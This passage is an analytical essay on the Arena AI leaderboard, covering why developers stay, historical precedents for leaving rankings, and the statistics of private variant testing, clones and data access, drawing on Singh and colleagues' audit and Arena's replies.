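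Cohere's behaviour is the closest thing to a test case, but it is hard to interpret. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere researchers complained to Arena in November 2024 that it was showing their model less often than its rivals, yet they submitted two more models in March 2025, as one would expect of a trapped developer. Cohere's private tests are weaker evidence of satisfaction than Arena's reply suggests, because the researchers say they ran them to measure how much repeated testing could raise a score, and that Cohere had done no private testing before. But Singh and colleagues also call Arena valuable and ask for changes to its rules. Cohere may have wanted a better leaderboard more than it wanted to leave, in which case it was trying to reduce the disadvantages of staying.

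A developer could give better evidence that it is trapped on the leaderboard, rather than satisfied with it, by publicly promising to leave if eight named rivals did the same. A trapped developer would lose nothing by making this promise unless the others acted, and a satisfied developer would not want to make it. It would also help to know which developers pay for private tests on venues with hardly any audience, where feedback is almost the only benefit.

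### What economists know about inertia

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied a similar problem in technical standards, where a firm may keep an inferior standard because other firms use it. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), they showed that firms do not get stuck with the old standard if they all prefer the new one and know this about each other. The last firm would switch once the others had, so the one before it can safely switch, and so on back to the first. Likewise, if all eleven developers preferred to leave and knew this about each other, the first could leave and expect the other ten to follow.

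They found that firms can get stuck when they are unsure of each other's preferences, as AI developers are. Suppose a developer thinks that all ten rivals will follow it with probability p and that otherwise none will. Leaving gives it 0 if they follow and −10 if they don't, while staying gives it −3, so it should leave only if p is above 70%. A few rivals that might be satisfied with Arena could be enough to keep everyone there.

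A slow exit is costly even when everyone follows. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that when a switch has to be gradual, those who move early bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Suppose the payoffs in the game are monthly and one developer leaves each month. The first loses 10 in the first month, 9 in the second and so on, for a total of 55 before the last rival leaves. Had all eleven stayed, it would have lost 30 over the same ten months. After that it saves 3 a month compared with staying, so it needs about eight more months to recover the difference. The eighth and ninth to leave lose the least, 27 each, so every developer has a reason to let others go first.

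The same paper describes the opposite danger, which Farrell and Saloner call excess momentum. Once a switch is under way, it can strand users of the old standard. Something similar could happen to a developer that is satisfied with the leaderboard. So far the model has kept the value of feedback constant as rivals leave, but visitors might lose interest in a site with few models. Suppose b, the value of feedback, is 4 when all ten rivals are present and shrinks in proportion as they leave. A developer then gets 1 if everyone stays and 0 if everyone leaves. But after eight rivals have left, its feedback is worth only 0.8. Staying now gives −2.2 and leaving gives −2, so the developer leaves even though it would have preferred that everyone stay.

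The comparison with standards is imperfect, because firms that leave an old standard usually need to agree on a new one, while developers that left Arena could each rely on different rankings.

### Who could best afford to go first

The first developer to leave needs a reputation that does not depend on Arena, and Anthropic comes closest to having one. In early September 2026 it had seven of the top ten places in the text ranking, and IT之家 reported that Claude models also held the first three places in Arena's coding ranking, with scores of 1552, 1552 and 1551. Outsiders would have found it hard to blame an exit then on poor results, but Anthropic also had the most to lose. By late November its best text model was fifth, so it would have given up less by leaving, but its exit would have looked more like an excuse.

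OpenAI had little rank to lose, since it was outside the top ten in November. It also has a famous chatbot and can collect feedback from its own users. Sceptical outsiders might still take its departure as an admission of weakness. Google had the least reason to leave because its models held the first three places.

Developers who are little known abroad would probably lose the most by leaving. In September the highest-placed Chinese model in the text ranking was Moonshot's Kimi K3, in twelfth place, followed by Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in twentieth and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 in twenty-second. But a new version of Qwen3.8 entered the ranking for front-end web development in fourth place. A developer trying to win foreign customers would struggle to get that kind of attention elsewhere. Moos did find that lower-status business schools could also do without some rankings, but those schools had good results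 in others to show.

How many others would follow also depends on who leaves. In the game, all rivals counted equally, but a few probably get more attention from outsiders. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each receive a quarter of that attention and the other eight developers share the rest equally. If a developer that leaves loses 10 times the attention-weighted share of rivals still in the ranking, a small developer would lose about 2.3 by leaving after the big three had gone, against 3 by staying. Those three departures would then be enough to make the rest leave, compared with the eight needed when all rivals counted equally. But the last of the big three would lose about 3.3 by leaving before any smaller developer had left, which is more than it would lose by staying.

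## What happened when others left a ranking

Universities have more experience of leaving rankings than AI developers do. Many American students consult the yearly lists of *U.S. News & World Report* when they decide where to apply, and schools have complained about those lists for decades. One college left alone in 1995, and dozens of law schools left within a few months of each other, starting in November 2022. Since both cases involved the same publisher, comparing them gives some idea of how much it helps to leave as a group.

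### Reed College leaves alone

Reed is a small liberal arts college in Portland, Oregon. In April 1995 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that many colleges were manipulating or inventing the figures they sent to U.S. News. Reed's president, Steven Koblik, then told the magazine's editors that he did not find their project credible and that Reed would return no more questionnaires. According to Reed College's *College Rankings*, the college would have liked to be dropped from the list, but the following year U.S. News gave it the lowest possible score in several areas and put it in the bottom tier.

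Colin Diver, a later president of Reed College, wrote in a 2007 article on the college's website that U.S. News had at first assigned low values to the missing figures. It later made what he called a more responsible attempt to estimate them from published data. Reed's rank recovered, but in a 2019 statistics paper, *A True Lie about Reed College*, Reed students Bailee Cruger, Huaying Qiu and Wenxin Du found that it was still far too low by U.S. News's own formula. They built models that predicted a college's overall score from its data, much of it from a federal survey that every college must answer, and compared the predictions with the published scores.

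| Edition | Published score | Predicted score (95% interval) | Published rank | Rank implied by the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 65 | 72 (66–77) | 54th | 37th |
| 2019 | 60 | 77 (71–82) | 90th | 36th |

Of the colleges the students tested, only Reed had a published score outside the interval. U.S. News ranked Reed 169th of 173 colleges for financial resources, but the students calculated that its spending per student should have put it 30th.

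In *Students Find Glaring Discrepancy in US News Rankings*, Lydgate (2019), who edits Reed's magazine, calls the gap a penalty for refusing to cooperate. The students were more careful. Berea College had also failed to report in 2009, but its score matched their prediction, so they concluded that U.S. News did not mark down non-reporting colleges in general. But Berea is only one college, and for 2019 the students had to assume that Reed was the only non-reporter, although 8% of ranked institutions had not returned the survey. In support of a penalty, Lydgate notes that St. John's College in Annapolis rose from 123rd to 56th in 2014, the year it started cooperating again.

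The effect on applications is harder to establish. Diver reported that the number of applicants to Reed had doubled in the five years to 2007. But other selective colleges were also attracting more applicants, and nobody knows how many Reed would have had with a better rank. The college accepts that thousands of students a year might cross it off their lists. It limits the damage by supplying data to guidebooks that describe colleges without ranking them on a single scale.

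Diver advised other colleges to withdraw only if they were ready to see their rank fall, would stop quoting it, and would leave regardless of what their competitors did. Colorado College expected its rank to fall when it withdrew, because U.S. News would keep ranking it using incomplete data. Since then, U.S. News has relied less on what colleges choose to send. Its announcement of the 2026 edition, carried in WHDH's *MIT, Harvard in the top 5 of U.S. News 2026 Best Colleges*, describes a formula based on data that all schools report or that third parties hold. Reed ranked 63rd in that edition, according to Fanli's listings page *Reed College*.

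### The law schools leave together

Yale Law School had come first in every U.S. News law ranking since 1990. On 16 November 2022 its dean, Heather Gerken, announced that Yale would stop taking part, and Harvard followed the same day. ABA Journal's *More top law schools boycott US News rankings* lists complaints that U.S. News did not count graduates on school-funded public-interest fellowships as employed, and that it encouraged schools to spend financial aid on applicants with high test scores instead of those in need.

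Other law schools soon followed Yale. TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard* shows that ten of the top 15 schools were out by 22 November, six days after Yale, and 13 by 10 December. By 10 February 2023 the boycott had 42 members. Michigan, the seventh of the top 14 to leave, had faced a coordination problem. Its dean wrote, in a letter quoted by Higher Ed Dive, that the school had discussed leaving for years but "it would have been difficult for us to take this step alone". The schools don't seem to have agreed to leave together. Fordham's dean, whose school joined in January, told The Harvard Crimson that the boycott was not a coordinated effort.

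Some law schools chose to stay in the U.S. News ranking. The dean of George Mason's law school, then ranked 30th, pointed out that most students don't go to a top-ten school and still look to U.S. News for guidance on the others. Chicago, ranked third, also stayed.

U.S. News said at once that it would rank every accredited school anyway. It could do so because the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, requires them to publish data on admissions, jobs and bar exam results. In a letter to deans reproduced by TaxProf Blog in January 2023, U.S. News confirmed this plan and promised fuller profiles to schools that answered its survey. It also changed the formula:

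- It reduced the weight of its reputation surveys, which had counted for 40%.
- It dropped spending per student, which had counted for 10%, and soon afterwards student debt, which had counted for 5%.
- It gave full credit for graduates on school-funded fellowships, as the leavers had wanted.
- It increased the weight of employment and bar exam results. These had counted for 21% and by 2026 counted for 58%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026).

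U.S. News put off dealing with the complaints about need-based aid and loan forgiveness. The *Wall Street Journal* suggested that U.S. News had changed the formula partly because only the schools could supply the spending figures and fill in the reputation surveys. In the ABA Journal article *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts*, Gerken says that seeing how U.S. News worked had "only cemented our decision" to leave.

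The next table tracks the 13 top-15 law schools that left the ranking. The April 2026 ranks come from TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026).

| School | Before leaving (2022) | First edition after (2023) | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stanford | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Columbia | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Harvard | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Penn | 6 | 4 | 4 |
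| NYU | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Virginia | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Berkeley | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| Michigan | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Duke | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Northwestern | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| Georgetown | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| UCLA | 15 | 14 | 13 |

The 13 schools' average rank barely changed, from 8.0 before they left to 8.1 in 2026. Seven schools ranked higher, five lower and one the same. UCLA's interim dean, Russell Korobkin, had predicted that U.S. News could not punish them without losing credibility, because readers would stop believing a ranking that dropped the top 15 schools to 50th. Reed lacked that protection, since few readers would doubt the whole list if one small college fell.

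Berkeley fell furthest. Its dean acknowledged that the school might drop when he withdrew it from the ranking (TaxProf Blog, 2022), but the fall probably has little to do with the boycott. U.S. News no longer uses the data that Berkeley withheld, and the law professor Derek Muller attributes most of the recent changes in rank to employment and bar exam results. Academics still rate Berkeley joint fifth.

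Many of the less famous schools ended their boycott. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) lists 62 boycotters for the 2023 edition, 53 for 2024 and 41 for 2025. Fourteen of the 62 were in the 2023 top 15, including Cornell, which had at first declined to join, and all 14 were still out in 2025. Eight of the nine in the bottom tier, where U.S. News gives no individual ranks, were also still out, and the ninth no longer appeared in the ranking. But 20 of the 39 schools in between, which had a rank to protect and less reputation to rely on, had dropped off the list of boycotters.

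It isn't clear that returning to the ranking improved the schools' ranks. Wisconsin returned and rose from 40th to 28th, but Penn State's Dickinson school stayed out and rose from 89th to 59th. Schools may have returned more for the fuller profiles that applicants would see than for a better rank.

### An unwanted rating and a ban on benchmarks

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to meet its obligations, sometimes without being asked. In 1998 Moody's offered a free rating to Hannover Re, a large German company that insures other insurers, and said it hoped the company would later pay. Hannover Re declined because it was already paying two other agencies, Standard & Poor's and A.M. Best. A *Washington Post* article reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-465* describes what followed.

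Within weeks, Moody's published a rating of Hannover Re that was only one notch below Standard & Poor's. Over the next five years it lowered the rating several times while still trying to sell the company its services. Hannover Re's finance chief wanted to give in and pay, but the chairman refused on principle. In March 2003 Moody's cut the company's debt to junk status, and within hours Hannover Re lost about $175 million in market value.

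Moody's was worried about Hannover Re's borrowing and the large sums that other insurers owed it. Hannover Re (2003) replied that 89% of those sums were due from companies that Standard & Poor's rated A or higher. The downgrade may have been an honest judgement from public data, so the case doesn't prove that Moody's punished a refusal to pay. But investors sold even though the two other agencies had seen Hannover Re's confidential figures and still rated it highly, which shows that good ratings elsewhere offer limited protection. Moody's later raised the debt out of junk (Insurance Post, *Moody's upgrades Hannover Re*).

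Database makers, by contrast, stopped others from publishing measurements at all. In the early 1980s, the researcher David DeWitt and two colleagues published tests of several commercial databases in which Oracle's product was very slow. DeWitt told eWeek that Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, phoned his department chair and demanded that DeWitt be fired. The university kept him, but Oracle added a licence term forbidding anyone to publish benchmarks of its database. Competitors copied this "DeWitt clause", and *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) named Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase among the companies using one.

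The DeWitt clause was legally binding because nobody could test the software without accepting the licence. It was also commercially safe once most large sellers used it, since buyers could hardly hold a lack of published results against any one company. Some firms have since dropped the clause from their own terms, as the data company Databricks did in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021). But many cloud companies still restrict comparative tests, according to Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking*. An AI developer could write a similar ban into its API terms, but if it were the only one to do so, outsiders would probably notice and wonder why.

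### Looking for an AI developer that left

There is no clear case of an AI developer leaving Arena. None of the large developers has publicly refused a listing or asked Arena to remove its models, and even those with grievances have stayed.

Meta had a public dispute with Arena in April 2025 over Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to appeal to voters. Arena then announced that it was adding the version the public could download. Meta didn't withdraw. MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026) shows Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in fifth place in July 2026, and Arena added a newer Muse Spark to its text and web-development rankings on 13 October.

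Cohere complained instead of leaving, which the economist Albert Hirschman called using voice rather than exit. In November 2024, it complained about how rarely Arena showed its model. A month later, Arena published a policy that promised consistent sampling across models. Singh and colleagues believe the complaint helped prompt the policy, but they say the differences in sampling continued, so they began the audit. They sent Arena five recommendations before publishing it. Arena's *Our Response* rejected the charge that large developers get preferential treatment.

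No developer has openly left the leaderboard, but that could be because they are satisfied with it rather than trapped. A developer may also have stopped private testing or stopped quoting its rank without saying so, since it would have no reason to announce either.

### What exit achieved, and how AI differs

The first schools to leave the U.S. News rankings could withstand a worse rank. Yale had the strongest reputation in its field, and Reed appealed to unusual students who were less likely to choose a college by rank. Oracle is the exception because it acted after a poor result, but it could enforce its wishes through a contract. None of the others escaped assessment, because U.S. News and Moody's could assess them without their help.

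The law schools got U.S. News to listen by leaving together. Hartcollis reported in the *New York Times* that U.S. News had rebuffed earlier complaints from the deans of Yale and Harvard. Within seven weeks of the schools' exit, U.S. News had spoken to more than 100 deans and rewritten the formula. Reed left alone and gained nothing comparable. Cohere obtained a written promise without leaving, so objecting can work by itself, though Cohere's researchers thought the promise changed little.

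AI developers could withhold more than the law schools did. Yale could refuse to return a questionnaire, but U.S. News could still use the data Yale had to publish. No similar rule requires a developer of closed models to give Arena access to them. Arena also cannot guess at missing data, as U.S. News did for Reed, because its main ranking needs people to vote on real answers. If Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all cut off access, Arena would lose many of the models its visitors come to try.

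But developers would also give up more than the schools did, because Arena gives them private scores and conversations, and U.S. News gave the schools nothing comparable. Developers also have less time to wait. A law school's reputation lasts for decades, and Reed could wait through years of low ranks. The model that led Arena's text ranking in early September 2026 was sixth by late November, and developers need new evidence that each new model is good.

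## Testing many private variants and publishing the best

A developer that stays on Arena can also use it before a launch. It can enter several unreleased variants of a model under codenames and release the one that does best in visitors' votes. The public then sees one score and cannot tell whether the developer tested one variant or thirty. Because every score is partly luck, the best of thirty tends to look stronger than it is. Arena acknowledges this effect but disagrees with its critics about its size, how long it lasts, and whether all developers have the same opportunity to test variants privately.

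### How a private test works

LMSYS described the procedure for testing an unreleased model in March 2024, and a later version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, keeps the same steps:

1. Arena adds the variant to battles under a codename.
2. Visitors vote on it until its score stabilises or the developer withdraws it.
3. Arena tells the developer the score in private and shares up to 20% of the votes.
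4. Arena removes the variant from the site.

A developer can test several variants on Arena at once and compare their scores. According to Arena's FAQ, Arena publishes a variant's score only if the developer releases that model and the model meets Arena's rules. This amounts to selective publication, because the scores of the rejected variants stay private.

Developers have an ordinary reason to want such tests. Near the end of its work on a model, a team often has several candidates of similar overall quality, each better at different tasks, and needs a way to choose among them. Willison notes that visitors also like trying models before anyone else, but he still found the scale of the testing surprising when the audit appeared.

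### What the audit counted

Singh and colleagues could not count private variants from Arena's published data, because Arena removes private battles before releasing it. So from January to March 2025 they ran a script that took part in about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all. The script asked both models to identify themselves and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes in which a model names itself, so the script should not have affected the ranking. The researchers collected about 500 more battles from Arena's vision leaderboard, which ranks models on questions about images.

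| Developer | Private variants, main leaderboard | Including vision leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 43 |
| Google | 10 | 10 |
| Amazon | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 4 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 2 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun, xAI | 1 each | 1 each |

The researchers could not identify 14 other variants, and they found none from academic laboratories. Meta's variants appeared in the weeks before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. Its entry, Llama 4 Maverick, then reached second place in the public ranking, but voters saw a customised version, not the one Meta released to users.

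The count is approximate because it relies on the models' descriptions of themselves. One of the variants credited to Meta, codenamed kronus, called itself Llama 73 times, but two others did so only once. The count could be too high because other companies can also build on Llama, whose weights are public. Nvidia's two variants described themselves as Nvidia models based on Llama, but another company's modified Llama might have given only Meta's name. The count could also be too low, because the script covered a small sample of battles and may have missed some variants. Arena confirmed the practice in a statement quoted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, saying it had helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4, as it had helped many other developers. It has not confirmed the figure of 27, but its list of factual errors in the audit does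 not include it.

Three months is also a short period, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it coincided with Meta's preparations for a launch. Developers with nothing to launch would have looked less active than usual. The evidence for earlier periods is indirect. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and Google regained the lead with a newer model on the 21st. The researchers infer that Google was testing several variants in parallel, since nobody develops two leading models within a week. That is plausible, but Google could have finished both models earlier and released them a week apart.

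The researchers had a stake in the outcome because Cohere's models compete on the same leaderboard, and Cohere would gain if Arena limited its larger rivals' testing. Singh, Nan and colleagues learned of private testing through their own submissions, according to the slides for their talk at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted their paper in 2025. They published the codenames and sample replies, so outsiders can check how they assigned each variant. Their estimates of how much a developer gains from testing deserve more caution because they depend on assumptions.

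### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a developer tests N variants, and write β̂ₖ for the measured score of variant k. If the variants' scores vary independently around the same average, Singh and colleagues prove that for any N of two or more

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

where E stands for the average over many repetitions. The best of several scores is higher on average than any single score. The reason is that the best score can only be low if all the scores are low. One variant has about a one in two chance of scoring below its true strength. The chance that 27 variants all do so is about one in 134 million.

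The size of the effect depends on how noisy a score is. When two equal models meet, the vote is like a coin toss, and from this Singh and colleagues derive the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. After n votes it is

standard error ≈ 347 / √n

in Arena points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The formula fits Arena's published figures well. For the 5,842 votes that Claude Fable 5.2 had in November 2026, it gives a 95% margin of ±9, and Arena printed ±8.

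On average, the highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is 2.0 standard errors above the mean. If a developer entered 27 identical copies of one model and collected 3,000 votes on each, the highest score would therefore overstate the model's strength by about 13 points. The next table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Identical copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
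|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Singh and colleagues use a simpler approximation, the standard error times √(2 ln N), which gives about 18 points for 50 copies at 3,000 votes. It overestimates somewhat when there are this few variants.

An extra 13 points would make little difference to a visitor, raising a model's expected win rate against an equal from 50% to 52%. But the top ten lay within 15 points in early September 2026, so 13 more would have lifted the tenth model level with the second. In late November, when the top ten covered 26 points, the same gain would have moved the tenth model to third. The 1,000-vote column matters too, because Arena's April 2026 policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed, though Arena says the number is typically higher.

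### Two trials on the live site

The arithmetic assumes that Arena's votes behave like coin tosses, so Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the site. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that can interpret images, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. They also submitted two variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had been serious candidates for release.

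| Entries | Scores and 95% margins | Gap | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1052 (±21/22) and 1069 (±19/23) | 17 | 4 |
| Different variants of Aya Vision 32B | 1059 (±18/23) and 1097 (±29/25) | 38 | 9 |

LMArena replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the scores are not meaningfully different, and that the researchers left out the intervals even though LMArena had supplied them. The current version of the paper includes the intervals. LMArena is right about the statistics, because with margins this wide, two identical copies would score at least 17 points apart in more than a quarter of trials.

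That does not answer the researchers' argument, however. They knew the copies were identical. Their point was that chance alone can separate two such copies by four places, and that a developer that publishes only the higher score gains those places without improving its model. Arena's table can still show one model above another when their intervals overlap. The trial is a limited guide to the size of the effect, though, because the margins suggest that each copy had only about 1,000 votes, and two copies are too few to estimate an average from.

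The larger gap probably reflects more than luck. The intervals for the two 32B variants also overlap, but requiring no overlap is a strict test. If the variants were equally strong, a gap of 38 points would appear in only about three trials in a hundred. But Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the extremes of what they observed, so the true difference is probably smaller. Nobody outside the large developers knows how much their variants usually differ.

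### The dispute over the simulation

The audit's most quoted estimate, the gain from testing many private variants, came from a simulation and has changed. A summary box in the current version still puts the gain at about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text and an appendix put it at about 50 points from 20. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes an earlier simulation that skipped the voting and drew scores directly from normal distributions. The current text describes simulated battles with scores fitted by the Bradley–Terry model. The 100-point figure is therefore probably left over from the first version, and 50 is the researchers' present estimate.

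Arena's main objection to both figures is that the researchers made an arbitrary choice about how much the simulated variants differ from one another. The gain depends on that choice. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that the variants' true strengths had a standard deviation of roughly 26 points. With half as much variation, the gain would have been about half as large. The researchers offer little evidence for their choice beyond the pair of 32B variants.

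Arena ran its own simulation of many identical submissions, based on real data from the site. It found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, an order of magnitude below the original claim. The formula above gives 14 points for the same case. Ties may explain part of the difference, because the formula treats every vote as a win or a loss, and a tie adds less noise.

The two sides disagree little about the effect of luck alone. In both their formulas, the gain grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as votes accumulate. Arena describes 11 points as minimal. That is fair as a measure of quality, since 11 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.6%, but much less fair as a description of rank, since 11 points would have covered most of the September top ten.

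The remaining gap between 11 and 50 points comes from real differences among variants. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that the audit confuses these differences with luck, and that helping a developer find its best model is "part of a benchmark's job". LMArena adds in its reply that any sizeable rise in a score has to come from a better model.

### Separating luck from preference

One can calculate how much of a winning variant's lead is real. Let s be the standard deviation of the variants' true strengths, and take 6.3 points as the standard error after 3,000 votes. If both follow normal distributions, the real share of the lead is on average

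s² / (s² + 6.3²)

The rest is luck. With 27 variants this gives the following averages.

| Standard deviation of true strengths (s) | Lead of the best score over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical copies) | 13 points | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

Luck accounts for most of the developer's gain if the variants hardly differ. If they differ a lot, the developer finds a variant that voters really prefer, and luck adds only a few points.

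New votes then affect the two parts differently. Votes cast after the model's release don't depend on its earlier luck, so they pull the score towards its true value. If Arena keeps the 3,000 private votes in the score, the 13 points of luck in the identical-copies case fall to about 6 after 3,000 fresh votes and to about 1 after 27,000. If Arena drops the private votes at release, the luck disappears at once. Hays and colleagues agree with Arena on this point, writing that private testing gives no benefit from lucky votes as long as Arena ranks the released model on fresh data. But a variant that voters prefer keeps its lead however many votes arrive, as the researchers' own formula also shows.

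Luck inflates a score most on launch day, when the developer most wants a good score to announce. LMArena explained in its reply that Arena used to list a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of the private test. The first published score could therefore be based entirely on the votes that had led the developer to choose that variant. If a developer had tested 27 identical copies, the best one's first score would have been about 16 points too high. Some people who read the launch coverage would not see later corrections.

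Arena responded with a warning label. LMArena's May 2025 policy marked a score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. If Arena kept the 2,000 private votes, about half of the score gained by luck would remain when the label was removed. The April 2026 policy covers every model with votes from before its release, even if the developer tested ten variants or fewer. It marks the model's score as preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but no longer specifies how many are enough. The label does not change the model's place in the table.

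### When the better variant wins

When variants really differ in quality, publishing only the best one can also change which developer ranks higher. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models. Family A was weaker on average, but its developer could test several variants, while family B's developer submitted only one. A's best variant ranked above B's entry.

An example shows why this can last. Suppose family B's single entry has a true strength of 1300. Family A's variants have true strengths that average 1280, with a standard deviation of 20, and its developer tests ten of them with 3,000 votes each. The variant with the best score will have a true strength of about 1309 on average. A variant that strong will still rank above B's entry after a million votes, because voters do prefer it.

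This result doesn't mislead someone choosing between the two released models, because the higher-ranked one is the one voters prefer. But an investor might conclude that A's developer is better at building models, when it was only better at choosing among them. B's developer might have had an even stronger variant that it never tested. How unfair this is depends on whether B's developer could have run the same tests, and on whether votes are a good basis for choosing a variant. A developer that selects on votes gets the model that voters like most, which may not be the most accurate or the safest.

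### Who can run these tests

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred developers. Arena responds that it published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows. It says large developers test more because they build more models.

The documents support Arena on private testing itself, since its 2024 policy disclosed that developers could test models anonymously and withdraw them. But they support the researchers on testing many variants at once. The 2024 steps describe how to evaluate "an unreleased model", so a small developer could easily have assumed that it had one attempt per model. In its reply to the audit, Arena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow multiple variants for everyone, and *Chatbot Arena Policy* later included that sentence.

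Arena ran nine private tests for Cohere, which is good evidence that Arena did not refuse smaller developers who asked. The audit found six Cohere variants, but Arena's count covers about one more month, so the difference does not show how many variants the audit's script missed.

Arena has limited capacity for private testing. Collecting 3,000 votes on each of 27 variants takes at least 40,500 battles, since each battle has two models. Arena shows new models more often than old ones, and private variants count as new, so Singh and colleagues argue that heavy private testing reduces how often public models appear. When public models appear less often, their scores take longer to become precise. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying that it tries to satisfy all requests "within our capacity". An open invitation guarantees equal treatment only if Arena also divides that capacity evenly when developers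 ask for more than it has.

### Clones in full view

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the scores of all tested variants. That would reveal how many attempts a developer had made, but it would not remove the advantage of making several. Hays and colleagues examined a ranking with no private tests and proved that a developer would often still gain by entering a clone, a second copy of a model already in the ranking.

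They assume, in Arena's favour, that all voters have the same tastes and vote exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so unlimited votes would produce a perfect ranking. As in their formula for a developer's benefit, they count only first places. Adding a clone then has two effects.

The lottery-ticket effect always helps the developer, because the clone collects its own votes and gives the developer a second chance to come first by luck. The new-competitor effect arises because the clone is also another opponent for every model. A strong clone takes wins from rivals but also from the original, which slightly shifts all the fitted scores and can help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues show that the new-competitor effect becomes small when the ranking has many models and many votes for each pair, so the lottery-ticket effect outweighs it.

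The theorem applies to models with a real but uncertain chance of winning. In rankings that carry a combined weight of at least ε for the developer, the model must have a probability of at least δ of coming first, and there must be a probability of at least δ that none of the developer's models does. For any ε and δ above zero, once there are enough models and enough votes per pair, one more copy raises the developer's expected benefit. A clone adds nothing if the model is certain to win or has no chance of winning. More votes also settle more contests, which leaves fewer models uncertain enough for a clone to help.

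A simple case shows how large the gain can be. If n developers each enter one equally good model, each has a chance of 1/n of coming first. A developer that enters k copies raises its chance to

k / (k + n − 1)

If eleven developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 9% chance of ranking first. If only one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 33%. If all eleven enter five copies, each developer's chance is back at 9%, and the site has to spread its votes over 55 entries instead of 11.

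Hays and colleagues simulated how adding clones of a model would affect its rank on Arena's largest leaderboards, using the standings from 1 January 2026. They treated the published scores as the models' true strengths, added between one and five clones of a model, generated new votes at each leaderboard's usual rate per pair, and recorded the rank of the highest copy. With one clone, some models rose by seven places or more. Further clones helped, but each added less than the one before.

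The gains were largest in the coding, expert and multi-turn (longer conversation) rankings. These had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and many models had nearly equal scores, so a few points gained by luck could move a copy above several rivals. Gains in the main text ranking were much smaller because it has more votes, about 100 per pair based on its November 2026 totals.

At the top, the simulated gains almost disappeared, partly because a model already in second place can rise by only one. But the number of places gained understates a clone's value there. If two developers each have one model, equal in strength and well ahead of the rest, each has a 50% chance of first place. If one of them adds a clone, its chance rises to 67%, although its average place improves only from 1.5 to 1.33. A developer that cares mainly about being first would find that worthwhile.

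The simulation measures what developers could gain, but Hays and colleagues do not show that any developer enters exact copies in public. Near-copies would work almost as well, and several versions from one training run could look like separate products. Arena also lists some models more than once for ordinary reasons. In early September 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each held two of the top ten places, at different computing settings. Buyers want to know how those settings compare, and the settings may produce noticeably different answers. But where two settings perform about equally well, the second listing gives the developer another chance to score high by luck, even if the developer did not intend that.

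## Training and tuning models for the leaderboard's voters

A developer can use private testing to choose among variants it has already built, and it can also train a model to appeal to Arena's voters. Taking part in Arena gives it prompts to use in that training, from the same crowd that will judge its next model. How much it gains depends on how many prompts it receives and on what the voters reward.

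### Who receives the data

A developer that serves its own model to Arena through an API can keep every prompt the model receives. If another company hosts the model, as often happens with open-weight models, the developer has to rely on public datasets or ask Arena for a sample of at most 20% of its models' battles.

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of battles its public models had appeared in. At the time, Arena had collected about 3 million votes on about 6 million answers.

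| Group | Models | Share of Arena data |
|---|---|---|
| All proprietary models | 119 | 61.4% |
| of which OpenAI | | 20.4% |
| of which Google | | 19.2% |
| Open-weight models | 83 | 29.7% |
| Fully open-source models | 41 | 8.9% |

Proprietary models are those whose developers keep the weights private. Open-source models have permissive licences, while open-weight models such as Llama have more restrictive ones. OpenAI's share of the data is about 1.2 million answers. A group of academic and non-profit laboratories that included Stanford and Berkeley received less than 1% combined.

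These figures probably understate the share of developers that test heavily in private, because Arena leaves private battles out of its published data. Cohere's researchers report that they collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three.

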